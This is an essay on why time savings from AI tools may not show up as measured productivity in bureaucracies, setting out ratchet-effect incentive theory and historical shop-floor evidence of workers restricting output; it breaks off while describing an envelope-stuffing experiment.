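# Why AI productivity gains may not appear in bureaucracies, and what that means for forecasts

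## What does it mean for a productivity gain not to appear?

Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to produce it. Labour productivity, the version most headlines quote, is output per hour worked. Syverson (2026) describes productivity growth as the speed limit for growth in living standards.

Governments have given AI tools to large numbers of office staff, and many of those staff report that the tools save them time, but their agencies seldom report more output or lower costs. One explanation is that people conceal the savings, because a worker who reveals that she can do more gets a higher target, and an agency that reveals it can manage with less gets a smaller budget. There are also more mundane explanations. Staff may spend the saved time on other things, the improvement may be of a kind nobody measures, or the tools may not improve the work at all.

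### The terms

A time saving is a cut in the hours a task needs, but it is not yet a productivity gain. If a letter that used to take a clerk thirty minutes now takes twenty, ten minutes are free. Output per hour rises only if the office stops paying for those ten minutes or gets something out of them. In September 2025, Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer, told a British minister that time savings "do not equate to productivity", according to Hansard's official record, *Civil Service* (2025). Output per hour also leaves out what the software costs, so economists also use total factor productivity, which divides output by all inputs combined. An office can do well on output per hour but badly on total factor productivity.

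Even a true saving of time can mislead about value. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026), from a research group that measures what AI systems can do, sets out the bounds, where "uplift" is the improvement that AI brings:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Counting only the time AI saves on tasks a person did before she used it understates the benefit, because it leaves out what she gains by shifting towards work that AI has made faster. But counting the time saved on all her current tasks overstates the benefit, because she would never have attempted some of them by hand. A policy officer who has AI summarise forty reports a week has not saved the time it would take to read forty, since she would probably have read only three, but she may well count all forty when she answers a survey about time saved.

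A bureaucracy is an organisation that runs on rules and hierarchy and is funded by a budget instead of sales. In a 1944 text republished by the Mises Institute, the free-market economist Ludwig von Mises defined bureaucratic management as management whose results have no market price. He thought the results could still be valuable, but that their value could not be calculated from accounts. His example was an export-licence office. A government that requires licences usually wants to restrain exports, so the number of licences issued per hour would be a poor measure of the office's performance.

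Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, added that a bureau exchanges its whole output for a whole budget, while a firm sells by the unit. A baker who finds a cheaper way to bake keeps the savings on every loaf. Under Niskanen's later definition of a bureau, quoted in a review of *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, nobody there may legally keep the difference between revenue and cost.

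Transformative AI means AI whose economic and social effects would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016) set out the idea for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it numerically. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the definition, productivity would have to grow at three to five times its historical average or more. Even in the boom of 1995 to 2004, by Syverson's figures, American labour productivity grew only about twice as fast as in the slow 2010s. The numerical definition makes productivity data the natural place to look for transformative AI, so forecasters have a reason to care when a gain that staff report does not appear there.

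### From a faster task to a national statistic

A gain in a public agency has five steps to pass:

1. A task gets faster.
2. The person who does it has free time.
3. The office produces more, or costs less.
4. The agency's results change: shorter waits, fewer wrong decisions, lower spending.
5. National statistics register the change.

The economist Tera Allas, in *AI and productivity*, describes a similar sequence in companies and calls it the "ladder of leakage" because some of the gain is lost at each step. Workers let saved time become slack, which is time or money beyond what the required output needs. Teams keep their old roles. Savings are each too small to change headcount, and finance departments leave budgets unchanged.

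Someone has to decide to turn freed time into more output or lower cost. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework*, the British finance ministry's guidance on counting savings, gives the example of ten staff who process 100 customer queries an hour. A new IT system lets the same ten process 150. If the budget stays the same, the Treasury classes the gain as "non-cash releasing", because the public gets more for the same money. If the department instead holds output at 100 and cuts the budget, it needs only about seven staff and the saving is "cash releasing". The Treasury describes the difference as a matter of choice. The example leaves out a third possibility, which is that nobody chooses and the ten staff go on processing 100 queries an hour.

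On Allas's ladder, a firm that captures its productivity gains can slowly take market share from firms that do not, so the economy may benefit even if most managers do nothing. A government agency such as a benefits office has no rival to lose claimants to, so competition will not make up for inaction by its managers and funders at the third step.

The last two steps fail in less obvious ways. An office can close more cases while waiting times stay the same, because applications have also risen. An agency can also improve its results in ways that statisticians don't measure.

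### Four ways for a gain to go missing

A hidden gain is a real improvement that a worker or agency conceals. The blogger 0x4d44, in *Dark gains*, points out that someone who finishes a five-day coding task in one day can take another day off without anyone noticing, and has little reason to report the gain. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2023) quotes, worried early on about workers who hide their use of AI for fear that it will replace them. Both are informal remarks and don't show how common the behaviour is. Managers may also conceal gains from the finance ministry, even when their staff have told them everything.

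An absorbed gain is real, but it goes into rest, extra checking, lower-value work or new demands, without anyone meaning to conceal it. The new demands can come from outside the office. New America's *AI Risks Creating a ‘Demand Machine’ for Governments, Report Warns* describes how AI makes it easier for residents to apply for benefits, file complaints and ask for help, so AI adds to the office's work as well as speeding it up.

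A productivity gain is unmeasured when output or quality improves but the statistics in use cannot capture it. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe an economy-wide "AI measurement gap", in which GDP misses improvements such as better quality in personalised services. Gains in government are especially hard to measure because statisticians have often valued public output at its cost of production.

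The remaining possibility is an absent gain, where the tool does not improve the work once errors, checking and unused output are counted. Even then, staff can sincerely report saving time, because they notice that a draft arrives in seconds but may not add up the minutes they spend correcting it.

These categories are hard to tell apart when a caseworker spends time checking, because her timesheet would look the same in each case. If she spends twenty minutes correcting the tool's own mistakes, there was no gain to lose. If she spends them rereading files that were already sound, the office has absorbed the gain. If she catches errors that used to reach the public, the gain has become better decisions, which go unmeasured.

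### An office of 100 caseworkers

Suppose an office employs 100 caseworkers, each of whom closes 8 cases in a 444-minute day, for a total of 800 cases a day. An AI tool then saves each caseworker 26 minutes a day, the average that civil servants reported in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Each caseworker can now close 8 cases in 418 minutes, or about 8.5 in a full day. The office could therefore close about 850 cases a day, a rise of 6 percent, or keep closing 800 with about 94 caseworkers.

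Neither result is automatic. The office can close 850 cases only if there are 50 more in the queue. If it has no backlog, it can raise productivity only by cutting hours. That is also awkward, because the savings add up to nearly six full-time jobs but are spread across a hundred caseworkers in half-hour pieces, and none of them has become redundant.

Suppose the gain has not appeared after a year. An official at the finance ministry sees 800 cases a day, 100 salaries and a new bill for software licences. On those figures, productivity has fallen slightly. She would see the same figures under each of the four possibilities, and would have to look inside the office to tell them apart.

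| The gain is | Where the 26 minutes went | What a closer look would find |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Staff, or their managers, hold them back on purpose | Cases take 52 minutes when no one is setting targets by them; the official record still implies 55 |
| Absorbed | Longer breaks, second readings, more email, new enquiries | Staff say quite openly where the time goes |
| Unmeasured | Sounder decisions, clearer letters | Fewer appeals and repeat calls for the same 800 cases |
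| Absent | Correcting the tool's mistakes | A case still takes 55 minutes from start to finish |

A gain can also go unmeasured in the national accounts alone. The office might close 850 cases and record them, but the accounts would show no change because they measure its output by its costs. The observer at the ministry would then see the gain, while an economist working from GDP would not.

Looking more closely is harder than the table suggests. Dunton (2025), in *Bosses need better insight on how civil servants spend their time*, reports that the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee found departments unclear about what their services cost and wanted them to make better use of technology that tracks staff time. Real offices are also likely to contain a mixture. Of the 26 minutes, staff might spend ten on corrections and nine on email, and not disclose the other seven.

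The four possibilities call for different forecasts. Hidden gains could surface quickly, even without better AI, if the terms that staff and agencies face changed. Absorbed gains will appear only when managers reorganise the work, which tends to be slow, and any part used up by new demand may never lower costs. An unmeasured gain has already happened, so the forecaster should correct the data and not expect a later surge from that source. An absent gain is evidence about the technology, at least in the version the office used, and only a better tool or a better way of using it would produce a gain.

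How people read productivity data has financial consequences. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US Congressional Budget Office built an AI productivity gain into its baseline projections for the first time in February 2026.

### The thesis and what would count against it

The thesis is that many AI gains in bureaucracies are real but hidden, because the people and agencies who reveal a gain can expect to be punished for it. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which an agent holds back performance now because good performance would bring harder targets or worse terms later. For the thesis to hold in the caseworker office, the 26-minute gain must be real, the caseworkers or their managers must know about it and be able to conceal it, and they must expect to lose by revealing it.

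A missing gain is weak evidence for any of this, since all four possibilities predict it. There is also a temptation to explain every disappointing figure away. Syverson warns, reasonably, that slow measured productivity does not prove AI is doing nothing. Organisations adopting a new technology spend heavily on training and redesign, accountants book that spending as a cost when it is really an investment, and measured productivity can lag true productivity for more than a decade. But a forecaster who treats every missing gain as a gain in disguise has stopped learning from the data. The thesis needs to make predictions that its rivals do not, and several findings would damage it:

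- Observers time whole cases, including corrections, and find no saving. There is then nothing to hide.
- Staff tell their own managers where the time went, and the managers tell the ministry.
- The gain is missing to the same degree where revealing it carries no penalty, for instance among self-employed people doing similar work.
- Workers compete to show off what they can do with AI. A reader who replied to 0x4d44's post expected exactly this, on the ground that a shrewd employee has more to gain from displaying a new skill than from concealing it.
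- Agencies that receive a believable promise to leave targets and budgets alone produce no more than agencies that receive none.

The promise is the most informative of these tests and the easiest to spoil. If the office also offers a bonus for extra cases, output may well rise, but some of the increase would come from people shortening long lunches that had nothing to do with hiding gains. To isolate hidden gains, the office would have to keep the rewards for good work as they were and change only what happens to the target afterwards.

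## Why would people who could produce more choose not to show it?

In the Soviet economy, planners gave each factory an output target, and the manager earned a bonus for meeting it. When the factory met the target, the planners raised it for the following years. A manager who could have beaten the target by 20 percent therefore had a good reason to beat it by only 2 percent. This is called the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The American economist Joseph Berliner wrote about the problem in 1957, and Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, counts it among the earliest recognized in modern incentive theory.

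### What an extra unit is worth

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, gave the manager's problem a mathematical form. A simplified version needs three numbers. The manager earns a bonus b for each unit above target and loses b for each unit below it. After each review, the planners move the target by a fraction λ of the overshoot:

next target = present target + λ × (output − present target)

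The manager also discounts the future at a rate r per review period, so a rouble one period from now is worth 1/(1 + r) roubles to him today.

Suppose he makes one extra unit this year and then returns to his usual output. He gains b at once. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs him λb. The year after, his usual output has pulled the target part of the way back down, so it is higher by only λ(1 − λ), then by λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Discounting these losses and adding them up gives a geometric series:

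future cost = b × [λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …] = b × λ/(r + λ)

Subtracting that from b leaves the effective reward for the extra unit:

effective reward = b × r/(r + λ)

If the planners close half the gap at each review (λ = 0.5) and the manager discounts at 10 percent (r = 0.1), the effective reward is a sixth of b. A bonus of 60 roubles for an extra unit is then worth only 10 roubles to him. A manager who cares more about the future has a lower r and holds back more.

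The formula assumes he stays in the job forever. If he will face only N more targets, the series stops after N terms and the effective reward becomes b × [1 − (1 − qᴺ) × λ/(r + λ)], where q = (1 − λ)/(1 + r). The frequency of review matters because r is a rate per review period. An annual rate of 10 percent is about 2.4 percent a quarter, but 61 percent over five years. The table keeps λ at 0.5 and assumes the planners pay the bonus at each review.

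| The manager's position | Effective reward, as a share of b |
|---|---|
| Leaves before the next target applies | 100% |
| Annual review, faces one more target | 55% |
| Annual review, faces three more targets | 24% |
| Annual review, stays indefinitely | 17% |
| Quarterly review, stays indefinitely | 5% |
| Review every five years, stays indefinitely | 55% |

Someone about to retire or move to another post therefore has little reason to hold back, while a permanent employee has a strong reason to. The quarterly figure depends on the assumption that planners close half the gap every three months. If they instead spread the same yearly correction over four reviews, moving the target by about 16 percent of the gap each time, the effective reward is 13 percent, not much below the 17 percent for an annual review. Most of the reduction in the reward comes from how quickly the target catches up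 with output.

Why do planners move the target at all? Output tells them something about what the factory can do. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, models a superior who starts with an uncertain estimate of what is achievable and revises it in the light of actual performance. In the notation used here, her best revision sets

λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of her initial estimate and σ² is the random variation in output. A superior who has watched the same process for twenty years has a small τ² and barely moves the target. A new technology makes her unsure again. If τ² and σ² start out equal, λ is 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation of her estimate raises λ to 0.8, and the effective reward falls from a sixth of b to a ninth.

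This is a problem for anyone introducing AI into an office. Managers have little idea how many cases a caseworker with a new tool should close, so they will base their targets largely on what the first users achieve. The first users therefore have the most to lose by achieving a lot. Hwang finds that the effect is weaker when performance measures are noisier, because a superior learns less from any one result. Hwang also finds that giving subordinates a say in setting the target helps.

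### Hiding what one can do

Weitzman's planners follow a fixed rule that the manager knows in advance. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) argues that planners seldom bind themselves to such a rule. Instead, planners look at the output, draw conclusions about the factory, and then set whatever terms suit them. The manager then has to worry about what planners will learn from his output.

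A two-year example with two kinds of caseworker shows the problem. The figures are what a day's work costs each of them in effort, expressed in money:

| | Closing 8 cases | Closing 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Slow worker | £80 | £125 |
| Fast worker | £50 | £80 |

The employer can't tell who is fast. If the job lasted only one year, he could offer £80 for eight cases or slightly over £110 for ten. Slow workers would take the first offer and break even. Fast workers would take the second, because it leaves them slightly more than the £30 they could gain by doing eight cases for £80. Economists call a surplus beyond what it takes to get the work done a rent.

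In a two-year version of the example, workers discount the second year by 10 percent. If a fast worker closes ten cases in the first year, the employer learns that she is fast and next year offers her £80 for ten, which just covers her effort. If she closes eight, he assumes she is slow, and next year she can again clear £30, worth £27 today. She therefore closes eight, because she gains £57 in total by hiding her speed and only about £30 by revealing it.

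The employer could try to identify the fast workers by paying more in the first year. He would have to pay at least £57 more for ten cases than for eight. But doing ten costs a slow worker only £45 more than doing eight, so slow workers would also take the larger offer, struggle through one year and leave. Bhaskar calls this strategy "take the money and run". No pair of first-year prices will separate the fast workers from the slow ones, although this was easy when the job lasted one year.

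If the employer could commit to the same two offers in both years, the fast workers would close ten cases a day from the start. Without that commitment, he loses two cases a day from each of them for a year. If each case is worth £20 to the office, he loses £40 of output per fast worker each day, which would have taken only £30 worth of effort to produce.

Freixas and colleagues derive the general condition for a setting in which the planner sets a quota and pays a bonus for each unit above it. An able firm hides its ability when the profit it gives up now by producing as little as a less able firm is below the discounted rent it would collect later. When the lost profit is well above that rent, the firm reveals its ability. In between, it does so only some of the time. In the better-behaved cases, a planner who wants the information should offer a larger first-period bonus than he would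 in a one-off deal. Sometimes his best option is to set terms so harsh that less able firms shut down, because able firms then have nobody to imitate.

They also work through a case in which the cost of production rises with the square of output. From their formulas, the bonus that makes the able firm certain to reveal itself is a multiple of what a unit of output is worth to the planner, after allowing for the cost of raising the money:

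multiple = √(δH/(H − L))

Here H and L are the productivities of the more and less able firms, and δ is the value today of a pound next period. With δ at 0.9, the multiple is about 1.3 if H is double L, but about 4 if H is only 6 percent above L, which is about the size of the gain in the office of 100 caseworkers. Small gains are the hardest to get firms to reveal, because a firm that is slightly more productive than its neighbour gives up almost nothing by imitating it and still benefits from the neighbour's easier terms.

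*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) uses the same reasoning to reach a broader result. In its model, a regulator sees what a firm's project costs but not the firm's effort or its natural efficiency, which can lie anywhere along a range. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme leads every firm to reveal its true efficiency. If one did, the regulator would know exactly what to pay each firm in the second period, and no firm would earn any rent (profit above the minimum it needs to take part). A firm could then gain by imitating a very slightly less efficient one. It would lose almost nothing in the first period, because small departures from its best choice barely change its profit, and it would earn a second-period rent proportional to the efficiency it hid. Some imitation is therefore always profitable. When firms differ little in efficiency, Laffont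 and Tirole find that even the regulator's best first-period scheme allows a good deal of it.

### Why employers break the promise

In both models, a superior does at least as well if he can commit in advance. Laffont and Tirole show that in their setting the regulator's best plan is to offer the same scheme twice and ignore what he learned the first time, which eliminates the ratchet effect. Why, then, don't superiors commit in this way?

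Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why a planner might not make a long-term plan or keep to it. The planner who made the promise may have left, and his successor may not feel bound by it. Long-term plans are expensive to draw up for thousands of factories. The planner may also learn things later, about the firm or the value of its output, that any sensible plan would have to allow for. Laffont and Tirole likewise note that the current administration cannot bind future ones. They add that nobody can write a contract for technologies that do not yet exist, although a worker who handles today's tools well will probably also handle tomorrow's well. A wise employee would therefore expect her performance with today's tools to affect what her employer asks of her with tomorrow's.

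Private employers who pay piece rates, a fixed sum for each item, face a further difficulty. Pieceworkers ought to welcome any technique that raises their output. But as Carmichael and Macleod (2000) note in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, firms tend to cut the rate once workers start earning a lot, and workers respond by restricting output and keeping good ideas to themselves. The paper shows that this outcome is inevitable in a competitive environment.

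*When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman 1995), drawing on earlier work, argues that workers have a reason to hide good ideas even from an employer they trust completely, if they can foresee that competition will force a cut in the piece rate. Suppose a firm introduces a new technique and leaves the piece rate alone. Its workers get better at the technique and earn more. A rival, perhaps started by former employees, can then copy the technique, hire people at a lower rate and undercut the first firm. The first firm then has to cut its own rate, even if it sincerely promised not to.

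Huberman models the choice as a simple game. Workers can give full effort or restrict it, and the employer can then keep the rate or cut it. Workers most want to give full effort and have the rate kept. They least want to give full effort and have it cut, which is the outcome the employer likes best. Because workers expect him to cut the rate, they restrict output, and both sides end up worse off than if he could have committed to keeping it.

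From about 1850, cotton spinners in Lancashire, in north-west England, worked harder, and employers refrained from cutting piece rates as earnings rose. The extra effort contributed significantly to productivity growth. By the end of the century, two printed lists of rates, one centred on Bolton and the other on Oldham, determined the earnings of 75 percent of the county's spinners. Rates moved 5 to 10 percent above or below the standard with the state of trade, but the lists stayed in place. Huberman credits local conditions for this arrangement. Fewer workers were moving around than before, each district specialised in its own kind of yarn, and mill owners and spinners could watch one another and punish anyone who broke the agreement. In Fall River, Massachusetts, where many spinners had come from Lancashire, workers moved often between mills and trades, machinery changed faster, and employers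 went on cutting rates.

Carmichael and Macleod cite Lancashire as an example of the non-competitive situations in which firms can use piece rates and still have their workers' cooperation. Their other example is the Lincoln Electric Company, an American maker of welding equipment. Both exceptions fit the theory, but two cases are too few to show how often such arrangements succeed. By the theory's logic, a public agency with no rivals should find it easier than a private firm to leave its targets alone. Pressure to raise them has to come from a source other than competition, such as a finance ministry seeking savings.

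Huberman sees no justification for cutting the pay rate when workers produce more because they have become more skilled, but he thinks a cut is almost unavoidable when they produce more because the firm has bought better machines. AI tools can involve both. The employer pays for the licence, but much of the benefit may come from workers discovering what to use the tool for. Each side can reasonably claim the gain, so a settlement over AI is unlikely to be easy.

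### What the theory needs

The hidden-information version of the ratchet effect depends on four conditions. Workers must know something about their capacity that their superior does not, reviews must recur, the superior must be unable to make a binding promise not to raise targets when output rises, and workers must have few good options elsewhere.

Holding back protects workers only if their superiors don't already know how much they could produce. If the finance ministry had timed the caseworkers' new tool itself, it could raise their target however much they produced. Workers can keep this information from a superior and still share it with each other. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes consultants who conceal from clients on fixed-price contracts how much time AI saves them, but share their methods with other consultants.

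Repeated review gives people a reason to hold back, and the table of effective rewards shows how quickly that incentive grows with the time they expect to stay. Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* extends the hidden-information model to relationships with no fixed end. In that model, when both sides are very patient and the firm thinks productive workers are rare, the firm ends up offering everyone the same contract and never learns who could have done more.

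A larger bonus is not a reliable substitute for commitment, although in Weitzman's formula a bonus six times as large would restore the original incentive at λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1. Edward Lazear argued in 1986 that strong incentives could overcome the ratchet effect. According to Bhaskar's account, Robert Gibbons then showed that Lazear's argument depended on a long-term commitment, and that without one the more productive workers still do not put in the efficient amount of effort. There may be other ways to make a promise believable. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows in theory that a firm with several long-serving workers can regain the ability to commit by making how it treats each worker depend on its dealings with the others.

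*The Ratchet Effect* (2024) finds that companies raise managers' targets after a good year, but that the managers then see the new targets as less difficult. If performing well also makes next year's work easier, a higher target need not be a punishment, so rising targets alone don't establish that the theory holds.

Outside options weaken the ratchet effect because a worker who can leave does not have to accept worse terms. Kanemoto and MacLeod (1987), in *The Ratchet Effect, the Market for Senior Workers, and Intertemporal Commitment*, find that a job market for experienced workers eliminates the effect, even if other employers never learn what the first one found out. An able worker knows her own ability and can move to a firm that pays by results. Laffont and Tirole point out that when a worker's pay depends on her reputation in the market, she tries to prove that she is efficient, while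 the agent in their own model may try to prove that she is inefficient. Laboratory experiments by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, also suggest that outside options weaken the effect.

This protection covers only what a worker can take to another job. *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers* contrasts its result with one by Gibbons, who showed that all piece-rate contracts are inefficient when the hidden information is how difficult the job is. The paper suggests that this difference may be why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less popular in manufacturing. A caseworker who is unusually good at using an AI tool can take that skill to another employer. But no other employer will pay her for knowing that the tool can do half of her current office's paperwork, so she has good reason to keep that quiet.

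Workers can have a reason to hide how much they can produce even when no bonus depends on it. Freixas and colleagues give the example of an efficient typist who "quickly becomes overloaded with work", which leaves her worse off even if her salary never changes.

### When nobody knows how hard the job is

Bhaskar challenges the assumption that workers start out knowing more than their managers about how hard a job is. When a firm installs new machinery, the workers may know no more than the managers about what it can do. In his model, both sides begin equally unsure whether a job is easy or hard. Both learn from the results, but only the worker knows how hard she tried.

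A worker who secretly shirks can expect to benefit later, because her manager will underestimate the chance that her job is easy. Suppose a job is equally likely to be easy or hard. A worker who tries has a 90 percent chance of succeeding if it is easy and a 50 percent chance if it is hard. If she shirks, the chances fall to 50 and 10 percent. Suppose she shirks and fails, but her manager assumes she tried. The manager then puts the chance that the job is easy at 17 percent, while the worker, who knows she didn't try, puts it at 36 percent. Next year the manager offers terms suited to a job that is probably hard, and she expects to do well from them because she thinks the job is more likely to be easy than the manager does. She would also have been more optimistic than the manager if she had shirked and succeeded, at 83 percent against 64.

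A manager who foresees this will want to tie pay more tightly to results, so that shirking costs the worker more of her pay. But steeper rewards also give her a reason to work harder than the manager wants in the first period. If her success persuades him that the job is easy and he toughens the terms, she can quit and lose nothing, because those terms would have left her no better off than her next-best option. Any reward steep enough to stop her doing slightly less than the manager wants will tempt her to do slightly more. Bhaskar proves that, without long-term commitments, the manager can get only the minimum or maximum effort in the first period.

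So the ratchet effect can arise even without hidden ability. A long-term contract that binds both sides helps. Strong incentives do not cure the problem, and it does not help to sign the contract before the worker has learned anything, which is the usual remedy for problems caused by private information.

The all-or-nothing result disappears, however, if the manager is unsure how good the worker's other options are, because she is then no longer exactly at the point where she would quit. It also may not hold where pay has a floor and workers always earn more than they could elsewhere. The ratchet effect then takes a different form, and the prospect of future reviews sometimes gives people more reason to work. Permanent officials with secure salaries are probably closer to that case than to Bhaskar's main one.

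His version also changes what an employer could expect from promising to leave targets unchanged. If caseworkers are hiding a gain, a promise they believe could quickly lead them to reveal it. If they have never tested the tool enough to learn what it saves, they have nothing to disclose yet, and the promise would only give them a reason to start finding out.

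## Do workers hold back output and hide better methods?

Workers described the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. In 1931 Stanley Mathewson published a study of output restriction, the practice of deliberately producing less than one could. One worker told him that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity", because superiors come to expect whatever they find they can get. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) reports that Mathewson concluded this was the main reason workers in firms held back.

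Workers also pressured one another to limit output. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) retells Mathewson's story of a man who fitted brass plates in a woodworking plant and found he could easily fit more than the customary number. His workmates warned him that if the boss noticed, they would all have to work at that pace and the company would cut the pay rate.

Stories like these show what workers believed, but not how much more they could have produced. Someone who simply disliked the job could also have given the same excuse for doing less.

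### The Bank Wiring Room

Researchers observed workers more closely at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in Chicago, which made telephone equipment. *The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978) reports that interviews with employees in early 1931 gave the first signs that groups of workers were restricting output. The researchers then watched 14 men in the Bank Wiring Observation Room until May 1932, without deliberately changing anything, and saw them settle on a common pace that kept output down.

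Elton Mayo, whose team studied the plant, thought the men did not understand management's economic reasoning, which kept changing with the technology. He argued that, in their frustration, they fell back on a group code that opposed it. The sociologist Donald Roy disputes this reading in *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (2000), the French translation of a 1952 article. He cites John Mills, a former telephone engineer, who recalled that Western Electric had a reputation for never cutting a piece rate. The company technically kept its word, but when a job turned out to pay more than it thought right for that class of worker, engineers redesigned the job and the company set new terms for it. If the men in the wiring room knew about this, they had good reason to be careful.

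They may also have held back output to protect their jobs. The researchers observed them during the Depression, when a worker might stretch out his work to delay a layoff even if he didn't expect a cut in the piece rate. Nobody varied the threat of a rate cut, so the observations can't separate the two motives. The difference matters for hidden gains from AI because a promise not to raise targets would not reassure a caseworker who is afraid of losing her job.

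Later statistical work has weakened the broader Hawthorne conclusion that good relations at work raise output. Franke and Kaul analysed nearly five years of data on five women who assembled relays in another room. They traced about 90 percent of the variation in output to factors the original researchers had recorded, chiefly tighter discipline (management replaced two of the five women), the Depression and the quality of raw materials. They did not reanalyse the Bank Wiring Room, so the claim that its 14 men held back output still rests on what observers saw there.

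### Roy's machine shop

Roy measured output restriction while working as a drill operator, a job he took as a student at the University of Chicago. For ten months in 1944 and 1945, he recorded what he produced and what the other operators told him. He did not tell them or the management that he was doing research.

The shop paid piece rates, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. Roy's hourly earnings formed two separate clusters, whereas they should have clustered around some middle value if he had worked equally hard on every job. He earned less than 85 cents in half of his piecework hours, most often between 35 and 54 cents. He earned between $1.25 and $1.34 in three-quarters of the remaining hours, and almost never earned more than that.

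The upper cluster came from a quota that the operators had set for themselves. Jack Starkey, an experienced colleague, told Roy that if he turned in $1.50 an hour on pump bodies, the company's methods department would arrive the next day, retime the job and halve the price, and he would end up doing it for 85 cents. Starkey also said that two operators on different shifts had competed to turn in the most, and that the company halved the price after they reached $1.65 an hour.

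On well-paid jobs, the operators worked fast until they reached the quota, then stopped. One said he regularly finished ten hours' work in four. On the night shift he could sit idle for the rest of the time, but his counterpart on the day shift had to spread the same work over the whole day because senior managers were present.

Operators put little effort into jobs that looked unlikely to pay at least $1 an hour, because they saw no point in straining for a few cents more than the guaranteed minimum. They sometimes slowed down further on large, recurring jobs to force the price up. Operators who shared one machine limited their output of a hinge part to two or three pieces an hour for months, and the company raised the price from 23 cents to 28 and then 31. One of them, Al McCann, thought he needed at least 16 minutes per piece, but when he lost patience and sped up the machine, he was soon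 making one about every 11 minutes.

Operators also held back on jobs that had no piece rate yet. The company timed new jobs before setting a rate, and Roy's colleagues told him to go slowly because the time-study men would compare his output for the day with his pace while they timed him. He made 64 gear parts that day. The next day, after the company had set the rate, he made 150 in seven and a half hours.

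| Kind of work | What Roy compared | Time lost in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid jobs, March to August 1945 | Hours he spent idle because of the quota | 1.4 hours |
| Twenty well-paid jobs, over ten months | The quota and the fastest pace he reached in tests | 2.9 hours |
| The badly paid hinge part | McCann's output before and after he stopped holding back | 3.5 hours |
| A job with no price yet | Roy's output before and after the company set the price | 4.8 hours |

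These forms of restriction have different causes. Stopping at the quota is the ratchet effect as the models describe it. Going slowly for the time-study men is too, except that the operators were protecting a rate that had not yet been set. On the hinge part, they made the job look harder than it was to bargain for better terms. Taking it easy on a hopeless job doesn't depend on secrecy, because the guaranteed minimum removed most of the reward for trying.

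The time-study result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to learn what a new tool can do. A manager who runs a trial of AI to decide how many cases staff should close is carrying out a time study, and the staff probably know it. Even an honest answer from McCann would have misled the company, because after months of working on the hinge part he still underestimated his own capacity by about 30 percent.

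Roy's larger figures need some caution. He based the 2.9 hours on fairly short tests, and a pace that a man can keep up for an hour may be too fast to sustain for a whole day, although Roy thought practice would have made him faster still. He also assumed that he was about average. Of the men on his shift who did similar work, four were better at it and seven were worse, but only three of those seven stayed long enough to belong to the group. The first figure is the safest because it counts his actual idle time, but it applies only to well-paid jobs. Over all 1,123 hours that Roy worked in those six months, the idle time comes to about 7 percent.

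That is close to the 6 percent saving in the office of 100 caseworkers. Workers in one machine shop kept a much larger gain from their employer.

### Was fear of a rate cut the reason?

Roy's colleagues talked constantly about rate cuts, but he wrote that this did not prove that fear of a cut made them hold back output. To show that, someone would have to change the conditions to remove the fear and then see whether output rose.

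Other sociologists who worked on shop floors mostly took Roy's side against Mayo. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) compares Roy's work with that of Tom Lupton, who published a study of two British factories in 1963, and Michael Burawoy, who took a job in Roy's old machine shop about 30 years after him. All three thought that workers who restricted output were pursuing their interests sensibly, given the limited information they had. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, Tom Lupton also objected that earlier researchers had treated management's goals as beyond question and assumed that workers ought to share them.

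But Pendleton and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't fit a purely economic account. Lupton found workers manipulating the pay scheme in only one of his two factories. Roy saw operators work fast when they had nothing to gain by it, treat the quota as a game, and slow down when they could safely have earned more. Some of the idle time Roy recorded in his diary may therefore have been unrelated to the price of the next job.

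Wartime conditions may also have made the ratchet effect Roy saw unusually strong. Jean-Pierre Briand and Jean-Michel Chapoulie, who introduce the French translation of his article, point out that wartime workers could not easily leave their jobs and that the unions had promised not to strike. In theory, the ratchet effect is strongest when workers cannot move to other jobs.

### An experiment with envelopes

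Cardella and Depew ran a small test of the kind Roy had asked for. They recruited people through a database at Texas Tech University to stuff and seal real fundraising letters for its alumni association. Each person worked alone behind a screen for two ten-minute periods, with a break between them, and earned 20 cents for each finished mailer in the first period.

The 42 people in the baseline condition earned 20 cents in the second period too, however many mailers they had made in the first. They had no reason to hold back, so their output shows how much people could make. They averaged 34.6 mailers in the first period, and about three-quarters of them made more than 29.

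The researchers then told a second set of people that anyone who made more than 29 mailers in the first period would earn only 10 cents each in the second. Someone working at the baseline averages would earn about $11.40 over the two periods by working at full speed throughout, or about $14.70 by stopping at 29 in the first period, assuming she was just as fast in the second.

In two further conditions, people worked in groups of seven. If four or more members of a group went over 29, all seven had their rate halved. Some groups could not talk beforehand, while others had three minutes alone in the room to discuss the task.

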